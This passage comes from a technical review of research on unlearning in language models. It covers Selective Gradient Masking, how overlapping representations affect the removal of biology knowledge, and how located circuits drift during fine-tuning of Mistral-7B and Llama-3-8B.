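The main experiments also lack a comparison with a random set of the same size. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of locating components before further training by CLUE's four authors and two others, later supplied one. In its test of removing hazardous biology knowledge, the model got 73.6% of the questions wrong when training changed only the located components, 71.6% when it changed random ones and 68.5% when it changed the whole model. Accuracy on the task the researchers wanted to preserve was 45.7%, 44.1%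 and 46.7%, respectively. Locating the components helped a little compared with choosing them at random, but most of the gain in forgetting over full training came from training only part of the model.

### When knowledge shares structure

If the representation of biology overlaps with that of other subjects, removing biology should harm those subjects wherever its weights are. Wybitul and colleagues tested this by training six language models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia. They used Selective Gradient Masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. The chosen weights were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block.

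The researchers measured the overlap by comparing the models' final internal vectors for biology texts with those for other texts. The more masked training a model had received, the further apart the two sets were, and the distance changed most between 40% and 60% masked training.

They then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model, without specifying which weights had learned biology. They compared the damage to other subjects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to the models with the least overlap as to the ordinary model. The third did only about 1.3 times as much damage to the ordinary model as to the models with the least overlap, a difference within the range of error.

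This is good evidence that how a model is trained affects how cleanly knowledge can be removed later, but weaker evidence that overlap is the cause. Masked training separates the representations, but it also concentrates biology in a few weights, and either change could make removal cleaner. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they can't alter overlap alone.

Medicine, chemistry and the other subjects closest to biology suffered more damage than the rest. The same is probably true of closely related entities.

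### Whether located parts stay put

A location may also become outdated as training continues. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on various tasks and repeatedly searched for each task's circuit during training. They measured a circuit's movement by adding up the absolute changes in each connection's effect. For example, if the effects of two connections change from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3, the circuit has moved by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, before any rescaling.

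Circuits moved substantially during training, even for tasks that a model had already mastered, so the components located at the start were a poor guide to those that mattered later. In Mistral-7B, training only the components located for arithmetic worked no better than training random ones. Training the components that mattered at the end of an earlier, unrestricted run worked better, but a researcher can identify those only after doing that run.

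Attention components moved much more than MLP components. Training the whole model to remove biology knowledge produced a distance of 0.84 for attention and 0.57 for MLP layers. Chen and colleagues think this is why localisation has looked useful in editing and unlearning, which mostly concern facts and therefore rely on MLP layers.

Restricting the training made the circuits less stable. In the same biology test, the distance for MLP layers rose from 0.57 to 0.74 when only the located components could change, and to 0.96 when only randomly chosen components could. Freezing a component evidently doesn't keep its role fixed, because its effect depends on what the components around it do.

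The components in this study were whole matrices, so individual weights or neurons might move more or less than these figures suggest. The closest evidence for entities is Yona and colleagues' finding that nearly all the top neurons in Qwen2.5-7B stayed the same after further training.
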